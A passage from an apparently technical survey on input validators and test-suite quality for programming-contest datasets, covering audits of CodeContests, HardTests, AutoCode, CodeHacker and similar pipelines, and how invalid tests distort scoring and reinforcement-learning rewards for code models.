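Researchers in language-theoretic security have developed this into a design method. They treat the set of valid inputs as a formal language, defined by a grammar. A single component, called a recogniser, should check the whole input against the grammar before any other code uses it, and the program should reject any input that doesn't match. These researchers argue that many vulnerabilities arise because programs scatter these checks through the code and act on data before they have finished checking it.

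Heartbleed, an OpenSSL vulnerability made public in 2014, was triggered by a malformed message that the specification covered. The message could contain a few bytes of data but give the length as thousands. The server did not check the length and sent back that many bytes from its memory, which could include passwords or secret keys. The protocol required the server to discard such a message silently.

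The mismatch between length and data in OpenSSL was the same kind of fault that UC-KLEE reported in BIND's comparison function. The BIND report was a false alarm because other code ensured that the length matched the data, whereas in OpenSSL the length came directly from an untrusted sender. A judge who saw only the function and the arguments that made it fail could not tell these cases apart.

C++ programmers call a function's contract **wide** if it defines the behaviour for every argument of the right type, and **narrow** if it has a precondition. Vectors, which are C++'s variable-length arrays, offer both. If `v` has three elements, `v.at(5)` must raise an exception because `at` has a wide contract. The behaviour of `v[5]` is undefined because `[]` has a narrow contract, which requires the index to be in range. A critic who makes a program call `v.at(5)` and sees no exception has found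 a bug in the library, but one who calls `v[5]` directly and gets a crash has not, because the critic's own call violated the precondition.

A secure program can use both wide and narrow contracts. Ramos and Engler make the same distinction without using these terms. They say that a correct program should reject invalid external input, while its individual functions usually have preconditions. Code that reads files or network messages needs a wide contract. Once it has checked the data, the functions that use the data can have narrow contracts and skip the checks, as Meyer recommended.

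This division of work also lets a critic strengthen a doubtful report. Suppose a harness crashes an internal function with a bad record. If the critic can construct an image file that makes the complete program pass the same record to that function, the crash can no longer be dismissed as the harness violating an unwritten precondition, because the program accepted the file and violated the precondition itself. Amusuo and colleagues suggest this kind of test as a better way to validate crashes than asking an agent whether they are feasible. Such a file can be hard to find, though, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

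For a library, the developers still have to decide which functions count as entry points and what callers may pass to them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers made that decision in advance by supplying the harnesses. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025, and teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source programs written in C and Java. To prove that a vulnerability existed, a system submitted an input file that made one of the harnesses trigger a sanitizer or a similar automatic check.

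Because a harness accepts any string of bytes, the judge did not need a validator for the submitted file. Teams also could not create a false crash by writing a harness that called an internal function incorrectly. Instead, the organisers had to ensure that their own harnesses used each program properly. If they had supplied the faulty LibRaw harness, teams could have earned points for crashes that no real photograph or attacker could cause.

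Fixing the entry point also limits what a critic can prove, because bugs that none of the supplied harnesses can reach do not count. Ordinary wrong answers do not count either, because the method depends on failures that an automatic check can recognise without knowing the task.

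## Audits of test suites: how invalid inputs reject correct programs

A hack runs against one program, but the tests in a dataset of programming problems run against every program evaluated with it, so one invalid input can reject many correct programs. Researchers use such datasets to score and train language models. A contestant who loses to an invalid hack will complain, but a model whose correct program fails just gets a lower score. Researchers therefore have to look for such errors, usually by running the test suite on programs already labelled "correct" or "wrong".

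### What one invalid test does to a suite

A suite accepts a program only if the program passes every test. Two rates describe how well its verdicts match the labels:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{correct programs accepted}}{\text{all correct programs}}, \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{wrong programs rejected}}{\text{all wrong programs}}.$$

TPR (true positive rate) and TNR (true negative rate) are measured over programs, whereas a validator's two kinds of error concern inputs. If a validator wrongly accepts an input, the test suite may then wrongly reject a program.

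Suppose a suite for the search task has fifty tests. Forty-nine are valid, and their arrays have no repeated values and at most 50,000 elements. The fiftieth is the unsorted array [30, 20, 40] with 20 as the target, and its stored answer, 1, came from a left-to-right scan. The audit uses 100 correct programs, of which 60 search like `exact` and 40 like `leftmost`. It also uses 100 wrong programs, of which the valid tests catch 80. The other 20 fail only on arrays of more than 50,000 elements, and 10 of these search like `leftmost`.

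| Suite | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The 49 valid tests | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| All 50 tests | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The invalid test lowers the TPR from 100% to 60% and raises the TNR from 80% to 90%. The higher TNR is misleading on its own, because the ten extra rejections are unrelated to the fault in those programs, which concerns long arrays, and ten programs with the same fault still pass. One valid test with 100,000 elements would have caught all 20 without rejecting any correct program.

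Adding a test can't make a rejected program pass, so the TNR can only rise and the TPR can only fall, if they change at all. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) shows both effects on 257 problems that received extra generated tests. The average share of wrong programs that passed every test fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but on 134 of the problems, fewer of the programs labelled correct passed.

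### CodeContests and mutated inputs

CodeContests is a dataset of more than 13,000 contest problems that DeepMind built to train AlphaCode, a model that writes contest programs. Codeforces cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters, so the tests the team could copy from it were often too weak. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the team created more tests by mutating existing inputs. It flipped bits in binary inputs, randomly raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings.

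Random changes easily break a precondition. The valid file in the hacking example has "3 30" on its first line and "10 20 30" on its second. Changing the 3 to a 4 leaves the array one number short of its stated length. Changing the target from 30 to 29 means it is no longer in the array, and raising the 10 to 25 puts the array out of order.

The team had no validators. It ran 30 correct programs on each mutated input and kept the input if all of them produced the same output. This filter removes many bad tests, but correct programs can produce the same output on an invalid input, as the judges' programs did at the 2000 ICPC finals. Thirty programs that search like `exact` will all return 1 on the unsorted array, so the filter will keep that input as a test, and the test will reject `leftmost`.

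As a rough estimate, if 5% of correct programs behave differently on some invalid input, and the 30 programs are a random sample, they will all agree on that input with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%, and it will pass the check. The team generated up to 200 tests per problem, so there were many chances for such an input to pass. Ten such inputs that each reject a different 5% of correct programs would together reject half of them.

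The filter also discards valid inputs that have several right outputs, such as arrays with repeated values, because correct programs may disagree on them.

The AlphaCode team checked its test suites by hand, examining one accepted program for each of 50 problems that one of its models had apparently solved. With the original tests, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. Adding tests and dropping problems with too few tests cut this to 4%. Because the team examined only accepted programs, the check could not find correct programs that the suites had rejected.

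*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) checked whether CodeContests' test suites reject correct programs. It ran the suites on solutions that the dataset labels correct, using the 122 test problems that had solutions in Python 3. On 35 of these problems, at least one such solution failed. The paper attributes the failures to malformed inputs produced by mutation and to tests that accept only one output where the problem allows several.

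EvalPlus, a 2023 project by Jiawei Liu and colleagues, handled mutation more carefully. It extended HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions whose few hand-written tests let many wrong programs pass. EvalPlus's mutations preserve the type of each argument, and people wrote input contracts for HumanEval functions so that EvalPlus could discard inputs outside the precondition. For a Python version of the search task, a contract would be a few assertions at the top of the function, such as one that the list equals its sorted copy. Writing these by hand is feasible for 164 functions but would be a very large job for 13,000 contest problems.

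### CodeContests+ and its agents

*CodeContests+* uses language models to write test generators and validators for 11,690 problems from CodeContests. For each problem, a generator agent reads the statement, lists the constraints, and guesses what mistakes contestants might make. It writes a C++ program that prints test inputs, along with about 20 commands for running it at different sizes and in special cases. A validator agent separately reads the same statement and writes a validator with testlib. When the validator rejects an input, it reports which constraint the input broke, and the generator agent revises its program until every input passes. A trusted solution then supplies the expected outputs.

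The validator gets a test too. The system runs it on the sample inputs printed in the problem statement, which must be valid, and sends it back for repair if it rejects one. This reveals crashes and some false rejections. It can't reveal a constraint that the agent forgot, because a validator without that constraint still accepts the samples. *CodeContests+* acknowledges that it has no automatic remedy for such omissions, so the fact that all its own tests pass its validators is true by construction and doesn't prove them valid. (*AutoCode* (2025) also filters generated inputs through a validator.)

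When the team ran its validators on the 1.18 million tests in the original CodeContests, only 67.1% passed. This is the most direct measurement of invalid inputs in any of these audits, but its accuracy depends on the validators. The true share of valid tests could be higher if the validators are too strict, or lower if they miss constraints.

The team also measured the consequences, using 1.72 million labelled submissions to 10,166 problems, each with at least ten correct and ten wrong submissions. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the original suite accepted at most 10% of the correct programs while rejecting at least 90% of the wrong ones. Because these suites rejected nearly all programs, their high TNR is little evidence that they can tell correct programs from wrong ones.

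The audit gives two main causes, invalid inputs and missing checkers for problems with several right outputs, but doesn't measure them separately. Invalid mutated inputs alone are unlikely to explain such extreme cases, because the agreement filter compares the outputs of 30 correct programs and would rarely keep an input that most correct programs fail. Either many of the inputs it kept each rejected a few programs, or something else was also wrong, such as the missing checkers.

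*CodeContests+* counts the problems on which both rates exceed a given threshold. With about 25 tests per problem, a quarter of the original number, the new suites' count was over 80% higher than the original suites'. With 98 tests per problem, it was almost twice the original suites' count.

False rejections also cluster in *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates verifiers, the programs that models write to check AI agents' work. For each model, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every example for their task, good or bad. An average TPR can hide this pattern. If a dataset's average is 90%, its tests might reject a tenth of the correct programs on every problem, or all of them on a tenth of the problems, and the two cases need different remedies.

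### HardTests: precision and recall

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used a similar pipeline to build HardTests, a dataset covering 26,600 problems. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the type and range of each value, list all constraints on the input, and write a validator, a Python function called `validate_input` that returns true only if the input satisfies those constraints. They also included a correct solution in the prompts, which they found made valid inputs more likely.

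The pipeline runs inputs that pass the validator on up to eight human-written solutions, which He and colleagues call oracle programs. If two of these agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline keeps the inputs with the outputs they agree on. Two programs are far fewer than AlphaCode's 30, but the validator has already checked the input, so the agreement mainly serves to establish the right output. For about a quarter of the problems, the model also wrote a function to compare outputs when more than one can be right.

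He and colleagues report recall, which is another name for the TPR, and precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the candidates are correct,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{TNR})}.$$

Precision therefore depends on who wrote the programs as well as on the suite, because a weak model produces many wrong programs and some of them will pass the tests. The comparison includes TACO, a dataset for which a language model wrote test inputs directly. The figures below are percentages, averaged over four levels of difficulty.

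| Suite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: precision / recall | GPT-4o: precision / recall | Human programs: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 / 79.0 | 87.8 / 75.4 | 81.5 / 80.8 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 / 86.0 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 77.9 / 86.3 |
| HardTests | 79.2 / 91.7 | 93.2 / 96.5 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

HardTests has the best recall in every column, but its precision on human programs is slightly below TACO's. TACO's suites are stricter on human programs and reject about a fifth of the correct ones.

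One experiment in the study shows why recall isn't enough to judge a test suite. When He and colleagues kept only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, recall on the 7B model's programs was 92.3%, slightly higher than with the full suite, but precision fell to 42.4%. Small, easy tests rarely reject a correct program, but they also miss most programs that are too slow. Of the wrong programs that the three tested models wrote, 30% failed because they ran out of time.

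The two audits differ widely on how often CodeContests rejects correct programs. If more than 4,000 of its 10,166 problems have a TPR of at most 10%, the average over all of them cannot exceed about 65%, even if every other suite accepts all correct programs. Yet He and colleagues found a recall of 86% on human-written Python submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. The gap may arise because CodeContests also includes problems from other collections, or because the two teams compared outputs differently. Neither figure should be used to state a false rejection rate for CodeContests without saying how it was obtained.

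### What invalid tests do to training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a problem, the tests give each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded programs more likely. *CodeContests+* gave a program +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. The training method then compares each program's reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

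A positive $A_i$, called the advantage, makes the program more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes `exact` twice, `leftmost` once and `hasty` once. With valid tests the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so `leftmost` has an advantage of about 0.58 and `hasty` one of −1.73. If the suite also includes the unsorted array, `leftmost` fails too, and the rewards become 1, 1, −1 and −1. `leftmost` then has an advantage of −1, the same as the buggy `hasty`, so training makes the model less likely to write a correct algorithm.

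A suite that rejects every program does less harm of this kind. All the rewards are equal, so each reward minus the mean is zero. The model learns nothing from the problem, and the computation spent on it is wasted.

Three studies trained models on test suites of different quality, then tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. Each study used a different selection of problems. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

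| Study | Model | Before training | Older tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeContests+* | Qwen2.5-32B | Not given | 62.2 (CodeContests) | 63.7 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 38.5 | 37.0 (TACO) | 39.4 |
| Themis | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 | 17.9 (TACO) | 18.6 |

The new tests give better results each time, but the margins are small. He and colleagues evaluated on 105 problems, so their 2.5-point difference is two or three problems. The gap was wider when the model had ten attempts at each problem. It then solved 64.8% after training with HardTests and 57.1% after training with TACO.

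The last row comes from *Themis*, in which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) used tests from several sources to train models to write code. Their pipeline also has a model write a validator for each problem, and the validators and later checks typically discarded 30% to 50% of the generated tests. But the clearest harm they found came from tests that were too weak. When they trained a model on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, wrong programs passed so often that the rewards quickly rose to nearly 1. The advantages then shrank to almost zero, just as they do when every program fails. The model's average benchmark score fell from 57.2 to 56.7, and rose to 58.8 when Ye and colleagues filtered the problems and added their own tests.

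*Themis* also measures the quality of its suites only by the share of wrong programs they detect. That share is 95.6% with the best model, against 89.3% for TACO's original tests. A suite that rejected every program would score 100%. The reference solution has to run successfully on each input, which rules out some bad tests, but the study doesn't report how many other correct programs the suites reject.

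None of these experiments isolates the effect of invalid inputs. The new suites also covered more cases, and CodeContests+ and HardTests added checkers. A direct test would add inputs known to be invalid to a clean suite and train the same model on both versions. Without such a test, the argument that invalid inputs damage training rests mainly on reward calculations.

### When the labels are wrong

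A test suite can have a low true positive rate (TPR), meaning it accepts few correct programs, for reasons other than invalid inputs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that suites written by language models for HumanEval+, the EvalPlus version of HumanEval, accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, mainly because the models had left out some of the right outputs. Discarding every suite that rejected a program known to be correct cut false rejections to 5% or less, and the remaining suites still caught 83% to 100% of wrong programs.

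This remedy depends on knowing that the program is correct. In the contest datasets, "correct" means that the program passed the official tests, and those tests can miss bugs. If 3 of 100 programs labelled correct are actually wrong, a perfect suite rejects all three and scores a TPR of 97%, while a weaker suite that misses them scores 100%. Shi, Yin and colleagues (*CodeHacker*, 2026) nevertheless take the labels as the truth. They found about 6,000 cases in which a program's label disagreed with the original tests' verdict, and they blamed the tests. But Ma and colleagues give an example in which an input found by their model exposed a bug in a program that the benchmark's own suite had accepted.

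*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports a similar case, in which tests added to one problem caught 26 wrong programs that had previously passed but also failed three programs that earlier checks had marked as correct. Manual examination showed that the new tests were right and the three labels were wrong.

A correct program may also be labelled "wrong" if the official tests include an invalid input, as they did at the 2000 ICPC finals. A new suite with only valid inputs will accept that program, which will lower the suite's measured TNR in the audit.

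Pipelines that learn from labels can build these mistakes into the tests. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs each draft suite on labelled solutions, shows a model which correct ones failed and which wrong ones passed, and has it revise the test generator. After up to three rounds, the suites reached an average TPR of 89.4% and a TNR of 90.9% on about 11 million solutions. The feedback came from the same collection of solutions, which may inflate both rates. If a program labelled correct has a rare bug, the loop cannot distinguish a test that exposes it from an invalid one, so the model may remove the test. To tell the two apart, someone has to check the input against the problem statement, either by reading it or by running a validator they have good reason to trust.

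## Experiments on building and testing validators

When nobody has written a validator, a language model can write one from the problem statement. But the model may misread the statement, and detecting such mistakes requires inputs whose validity is already known. Researchers have taken evidence of validity from the model itself, official tests, agreement among accepted programs, and the behaviour of the program under test. The choice of evidence determines which of the validator's errors they can find.

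### An exam written by the same model

The system described in *AutoCode* prepares tests for contest problems. It builds a validator in four steps:

1. A model reads the problem statement and writes 40 labelled inputs. Ten are valid and 30 are nearly valid, meaning that a small change would make them valid.
2. The model writes three candidate validators.
3. The system runs each candidate on all 40 inputs and counts how often its verdict matches the label.
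4. It keeps the candidate with the highest count and uses it to filter the tests it generates later.

Nearly valid inputs are a harder test for a validator than random text, which almost any validator will reject. In one problem, the program must place two perpendicular segments in a box of width $X$ and height $Y$, with whole-number coordinates and each segment at least $K$ long. The problem statement guarantees that this is possible. In a 4 by 4 box, $K = 5$ is valid because both diagonals are about 5.66 long. $K = 6$ is invalid even though all three numbers are within the stated limits, so a validator that checks only the limits wrongly accepts this input.

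The same example shows the weakness of letting one model write both the validator and the labelled inputs that test it. *AutoCode* explains that $K = 6$ is invalid because not even one segment of that length fits in the box. If the model turned this explanation into a general rule and accepted every input for which one such segment fits, it would classify both examples correctly. But it would also wrongly accept a box 10 wide and 1 high with $K = 5$, where one segment of that length fits but a second one perpendicular to it does not. If the model used the same rule to label the test inputs, a correct candidate would score lower for rejecting this box. There is no sign that the model made this mistake, but the procedure could not have detected it. The tests catch mistakes that affect only some candidates, such as a wrong comparison sign.

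The scoring also favours strict validators, because three quarters of the inputs are invalid. A candidate that rejects everything scores 30 out of 40, while one that accepts everything scores 10. If one candidate wrongly rejects 3 of the 10 valid inputs and another wrongly accepts 4 of the 30 invalid ones, the stricter candidate wins by 37 to 36. There is no pass mark, so the winner may have given several wrong verdicts.

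*AutoCode* measures the consistency of complete test suites, which is the share of submissions on which a suite's verdict matches the official one. It does not report how accurate the chosen validators are. The main comparison uses 7,538 problems with 26 human submissions each, half of them correct, and gives its results as percentages.

| Test suite | Consistency | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
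|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9 | 46.3 | 7.7 |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9 | 31.6 | 8.6 |
| TACO | 80.7 | 26.9 | 11.5 |
| HardTests | 81.0 | 25.8 | 12.1 |
| AutoCode | 91.1 | 14.1 | 3.7 |

On another 720 recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode's consistency was 98.7%, and its suites rejected only 1.2% of correct programs. The paper's summary compares the 98.7% with 81% for HardTests, but the fair comparison is between AutoCode's 91.1% and HardTests' 81.0%. The 98.7% comes from different problems, with submissions written by models, and AutoCode used GPT-5 there instead of OpenAI's older o3.

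All five suites reject correct programs more often than they accept wrong ones. *AutoCode* says invalid inputs are "often" the cause, but does not count the cases. Its ablation, which removes one part of the system at a time, doesn't show how many rejections invalid inputs cause either. The share of correct programs rejected rose from 1.2% to 1.3% without the exam for choosing a validator, and to 1.4% without the exam for choosing a checker, both within the margin of error. These versions still had a validator, so the result shows only that choosing among three candidates added little when GPT-5 wrote them. Removing the improvements to the prompts raised the share more, to 2.9%.

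### Attacking the validator from both sides

Shi and colleagues replace the fixed exam with an attacker that can read the validator's code. Their system, CodeHacker, works in a loop:

1. A model writes a validator from the problem's constraints.
2. The model studies the validator and writes two inputs, an illegal one that it hopes the validator will accept and a legal edge case that it hopes the validator will reject.
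3. If either attack succeeds, the model receives the failed cases and writes a new validator.
4. If both attacks fail, the model tries again. The loop ends after a set number of failed rounds in a row.

A fixed exam may miss the line that contains the bug, whereas an attacker who reads the code can target it. Two validators from CodeContests+ had bugs that such an attacker could look for. In one problem, memory blocks have size $2^b$, and the statement allows $b$ to be 0. The validator required $b$ to be at least 1, so it rejected every input containing a block of size 1. In another, a social network has up to 2,000 people and at most 100,000 pairs of friends. The validator allowed every possible pair, almost two million, so a program fast enough for the real limit could run out of time. An attacker could expose the block-size error with a legal edge case and the friend-limit error with an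 illegal input.

The attacker's labels can still be wrong. Suppose it labels [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] as illegal because the array contains repeated values, which the search task allows. A correct validator accepts the array, so the loop treats this as a successful attack and changes the validator until it rejects valid inputs. For checkers, Shi and colleagues guard against such mistakes by having a separate model review the attacker's example before the system uses it, but they describe no such review for validators.

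The team manually reviewed all the validators and checkers that the loop had changed. Experts wrote or patched the tools in under 5% of cases, mostly for difficult problems, such as those that guarantee the graph has a path visiting every vertex. Experts also examined 600 randomly chosen hacks and found all of them valid, so the true share of invalid hacks is probably below about 0.5%. This is good evidence that the validators accepted few invalid hacks, but it applies to a process with human review, and it doesn't measure how many valid hacks the validators rejected.

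The ablation covers 1,000 problems that need a special checker. Each row adds one change to those above it.

| Test suite | Wrong programs rejected (%) | Correct programs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 82.18 | 95.34 |
| With repaired validators | 82.08 | 95.50 |
| With repaired checkers | 84.04 | 96.62 |
| With new hacks | 96.05 | 96.38 |

Repairing the validators slightly lowered the share of wrong programs rejected. Shi and colleagues call this a masking effect. Some wrong programs had been failing only on invalid inputs, and they passed once those inputs were removed. The direction of the change is as expected, since removing tests can only let more programs pass. Both effects are tiny, also as expected, because CodeContests+ had already filtered its tests through validators, and 99.7% of those tests passed the repaired validators.

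The repaired validators accepted 97.3% of the tests in HardTests, but only 81.8% in TACO and 71.4% in CodeContests, which are older datasets. The CodeContests figure is close to the 67.1% that CodeContests+ obtained with its own validators. This agreement makes it more likely that around 30% of the CodeContests tests really are invalid, but language models wrote validators for both measurements and could have misread some problems in the same way.

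Shi and colleagues also indirectly support *AutoCode*'s claim about false rejections. After they removed invalid inputs from CodeContests, its suites accepted 99.0% of correct programs on 1,000 problems with ordinary output comparison. *AutoCode* found that the unfiltered suites accepted 53.7%. Invalid inputs may not explain all of this large gap, because the two teams used different problems and submissions, and Shi and colleagues' sample excluded the problems where missing checkers cause the most false rejections. Running the same suites before and after filtering would show how much of the gap comes from invalid inputs.

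### Official tests and the agreement of accepted programs

Validators can be tested on existing inputs instead of model-generated ones. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WEDGE, a system that looks for inputs on which contest programs run slowly. WEDGE has GPT-4o write a validator for each problem and runs it on tests from the original contest sites. If the validator rejects any of these tests, WEDGE returns the error to GPT-4o for another attempt, for up to five rounds. If no attempt passes, WEDGE drops the problem. GPT-4o produced passing validators for 289 of the 300 selected problems, 280 of them in the first round.

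Official tests are better evidence than tests the model writes itself, because they aren't affected by its misreadings. But almost all of them are valid inputs, which, like the sample inputs CodeContests+ uses, can reveal only false rejections. The 289 successes therefore don't measure accuracy, and the team acknowledges that passing doesn't prove a validator correct.

WEDGE adds a consensus filter to catch invalid inputs that the validator accepts. It runs all the programs labelled correct on each new input and discards the input if more than 5% of them disagree with the rest. The reasoning is that correct programs should agree on a valid input, while an invalid one may affect them differently. Another passage in the paper describes a stricter rule that discards an input on any disagreement.

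WEDGE's filter allows up to 5% of correct programs to disagree, while AlphaCode's required 30 correct programs to agree unanimously, so the two let through different invalid inputs. An invalid input that breaks 10% of correct programs has about a 4% chance of passing AlphaCode's filter and always fails WEDGE's. One that breaks 4% has about a 29% chance of passing AlphaCode's filter and always passes WEDGE's if there are enough programs to measure 4%. With fewer than 20 programs, a single disagreement exceeds 5%, so WEDGE's filter also requires unanimity.

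A consensus filter also removes valid inputs, for three main reasons:

- **Several outputs are right.** As with AlphaCode's filter, correct programs can disagree on a valid input. WEDGE avoids this by excluding problems with several right outputs, which means its method doesn't cover them.
- **Some programs labelled correct are wrong.** Suppose the official tests for the search task contain no array longer than 50,000, and 10% of the accepted programs fail on longer ones. Every longer array then produces 10% disagreement, so the filter discards exactly the tests that would expose the fault.
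- **Some programs run out of time.** If the filter counts a timeout as a different output, it discards inputs that are slow for many programs. Those are the inputs a performance study is looking for.

The loss from wrong labels is the most serious for a critic. A witness is valuable when it exposes a fault that earlier tests missed, but the more accepted programs share that fault, the more the witness looks like an invalid input. Lowering the 5% limit removes more invalid inputs and more of these witnesses, while raising it keeps more of both. No limit can separate the two, because the filter does not use the specification.

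### Treating every crash as an invalid input

The methods above rely on official tests, labelled programs or a specification clear enough to turn into code. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, consider a user who has only a description of the task and one program of unknown quality. Their system, TRAILS, lets the program itself decide which inputs are valid:

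1. A model divides the specification into scenarios and writes inputs for each.
2. TRAILS runs the program on these inputs. If an input causes a crash that the program does not handle, TRAILS treats the input as invalid.
3. The model sees the error and rewrites the input, on the assumption that the program is correct. After three failed attempts, TRAILS skips the scenario.
4. For each remaining input, the model sees the specification, the input and the output, but not the code. It judges whether the output is right.
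5. TRAILS accepts the program if the share of outputs judged right reaches a threshold. A threshold of 80% gave the best results overall.

Tambon and Papadakis justify the rule about crashes by pointing out that when a program crashes on an input that a model wrote, either the program or the input may be at fault, and it is hard to tell which. Bad inputs were common in their experiments. On CoCoClaNeL, a set of contest problems whose programs read standard input (text passed to a program as it runs), most repairs were needed because the model got the input format wrong.

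But the rule also hides real crashes. In one example, a program must find the fewest operations that turn a number $x$ into a number $y$. It may add 1, subtract 1, or divide by 5 or 11 when the division is exact. For $x = 26$ and $y = 1$ the answer is 3, via 25 and 5. The program under test handles $x \le y$ correctly, but whenever $x > y$ it calls itself endlessly until it crashes. TRAILS had identified $x > y$ as a scenario to test, but it discarded every input in that scenario as invalid, found the remaining outputs correct, and accepted the program.

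TRAILS replaces the precondition $P(x)$ in the correctness formula with "the program does not crash on $x$". A crash can then never count as a failure, even when the task clearly allows the input. The precondition also changes from program to program. If a correct solution returns 3 for the pair (26, 1) and the faulty one crashes, the input is valid for the first and invalid for the second, so a judge comparing them would lose this witness that they differ.

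As a partial safeguard, TRAILS declares the program wrong if several scenarios in a row produce no usable input. This catches programs that crash on nearly everything, but not those that crash in one scenario out of three.

Even so, TRAILS did better than asking the same model to read the code and give a verdict. Tambon and Papadakis measured this with a correlation score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With the 80% threshold, TRAILS scored higher for all three models on both datasets. For Qwen3-Coder, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.66 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.19 to 0.25 on CoCoClaNeL. Seeing real outputs evidently helped more than discarding crashes hurt. Discarding crashes may be tolerable for estimating whether a program is probably right, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether a critic's input counts.

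### What an input grammar can express

A grammar describes valid inputs by rules instead of by a program that checks them. In a **context-free grammar**, each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols or characters, whatever surrounds it. This grammar describes a count on one line and a list of numbers on the next:

```
Input -> Number newline List
List  -> Number
List  -> Number space List
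```

We start from `Input` and apply rules until only characters remain. The rules that turn `Number` into digits are omitted here. Such grammars can express the order of the parts, the separators between them and nesting such as matched brackets.

The grammar above does not make the count match the list, so it can produce "3" followed by five numbers as well as "3" followed by three. Context-free grammars can match quantities only in limited ways. *Language Generation* (2025), a paper on learning languages from examples, gives the standard examples. A context-free grammar can describe some number of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s, using a rule that adds one of each at a time, but it cannot describe equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s.

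If contest inputs wrote the count in tally marks, a context-free grammar could make it match the length of the list, because one rule could add a mark to the count and a number to the list at the same time. This fails with decimal counts. Any long enough string from a context-free grammar contains one or two pieces that can be repeated together any number of times without leaving the language. Each repetition adds the same amount of text, but each extra digit in the count makes the required list about ten times as long, so the list soon becomes too short. With a limit such as 100,000, there are finitely many possible lengths and a grammar can cover them, but only by building the arithmetic of that particular limit into its rules.

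One common remedy is a **counter**, which stores the number when the grammar produces it, decreases by one with each list element, and stops the list at zero. The other is a **side condition**, which leaves the grammar as it is and adds a separate requirement, such as "the value of the first number equals the length of the list". *LogiCase* (2025), on generating tests for contest problems, uses grammars with counters. ISLa, a language for specifying program inputs, attaches logical conditions to parts of a grammar.

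The specification for the search task needs more than a counter, because the array must be sorted and contain the target, and checking this means comparing numbers in different places. Side conditions can state each requirement in one line. They then check roughly what the loop at the end of the testlib validator checks, while the grammar covers what the `read` calls check.

*Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (2018) presents a technique for deriving a grammar from a program without any sample inputs. A simple tool can then use the grammar to print thousands to millions of syntactically valid inputs a minute, meaning inputs that have the form the program accepts. However, a judge should not use such a grammar as the precondition, because it describes what one program reads and not what the task allows. A grammar derived from `exact` would permit unsorted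 arrays, since `exact` reads them without reporting an error.

### Valid by construction, or checked afterwards

A grammar with suitable conditions can check an input or produce one. For the search task, a generator can draw $n$ numbers, sort them and pick one as the target, so every input it produces is valid by construction. A generator could instead draw arrays at random and leave a validator to discard the unsorted ones. With ten different numbers, only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders is sorted, so almost all the work would be wasted.

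WEDGE had a similar problem. Its fuzzer normally flips bits and inserts bytes, which makes most contest inputs invalid. The team therefore had GPT-4o write a program for each problem that alters inputs while respecting the constraints. About 80% of these programs passed a three-minute trial on the first attempt, and further rounds of repair raised this only to 83%. Passing meant that the program ran and produced new inputs, so WEDGE still had to check that those inputs were valid.

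A generator can produce only valid inputs and still miss important ones. If it draws five numbers from a range of two billion, it will almost never print a repeated value, so the difference between `exact` and `leftmost` will go unnoticed. A validator doesn't have this bias when it checks an input from another source.

*rStar-Coder* (2025), which describes a dataset of 418,000 contest-style problems, combines the two methods. For each problem, GPT-4o writes one function that generates inputs of a chosen size and another that validates them, and the pipeline keeps only inputs that pass. This protects against a mistake in one function, but less so against a mistake in both. In the paper's example, the problem allows an array of length 1, but the generator and the validator both require at least 2. Because both functions share this error, the pipeline would never produce a one-element array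 and would reject one from any other source.

The paper's 96.8% accuracy figure is the share of 3,150 inputs for which a majority of model-written solutions gave the same output as a trusted solution. It supports the method for labelling outputs but does not measure these validators, so it does not show how many valid inputs they excluded.

A judge can also apply construction to a critic's evidence by building the input from a description the critic submits. Instead of an array, the critic could submit a starting value, the gaps between consecutive elements (each zero or more) and the target's position. For [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with target 20, the critic would submit the starting value 10, the gaps 10, 0, 0 and 10, and position 1. The judge's code then builds an array that is always sorted and contains the target. Every valid input has such a description, so the critic can still submit any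 of them, and the judge only has to check the limits on length and size.

This works for some preconditions that are hard to check directly. To produce a graph with a round trip through every point, the code can create the trip first and then add other connections. This method works less easily when the solution must be unique, because building a formula around one satisfying assignment does not rule out a second.

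## Experiments on language models that produce counterexamples

The amount of work a validator has to do depends on what critics submit. Researchers have measured what language models submit on contest problems. The model reads a problem statement and a program, then writes a short script that prints an input, so it can produce a very long input without writing it out in full.

A model can fail to produce a counterexample in several ways. It may not try, its script may crash, or the input may break the task's rules. The input may also be valid, but the program handles it correctly. If the judge has no trusted reference solution, the model may also be wrong about the correct output.

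### REFUTE: harmless inputs and faulty references

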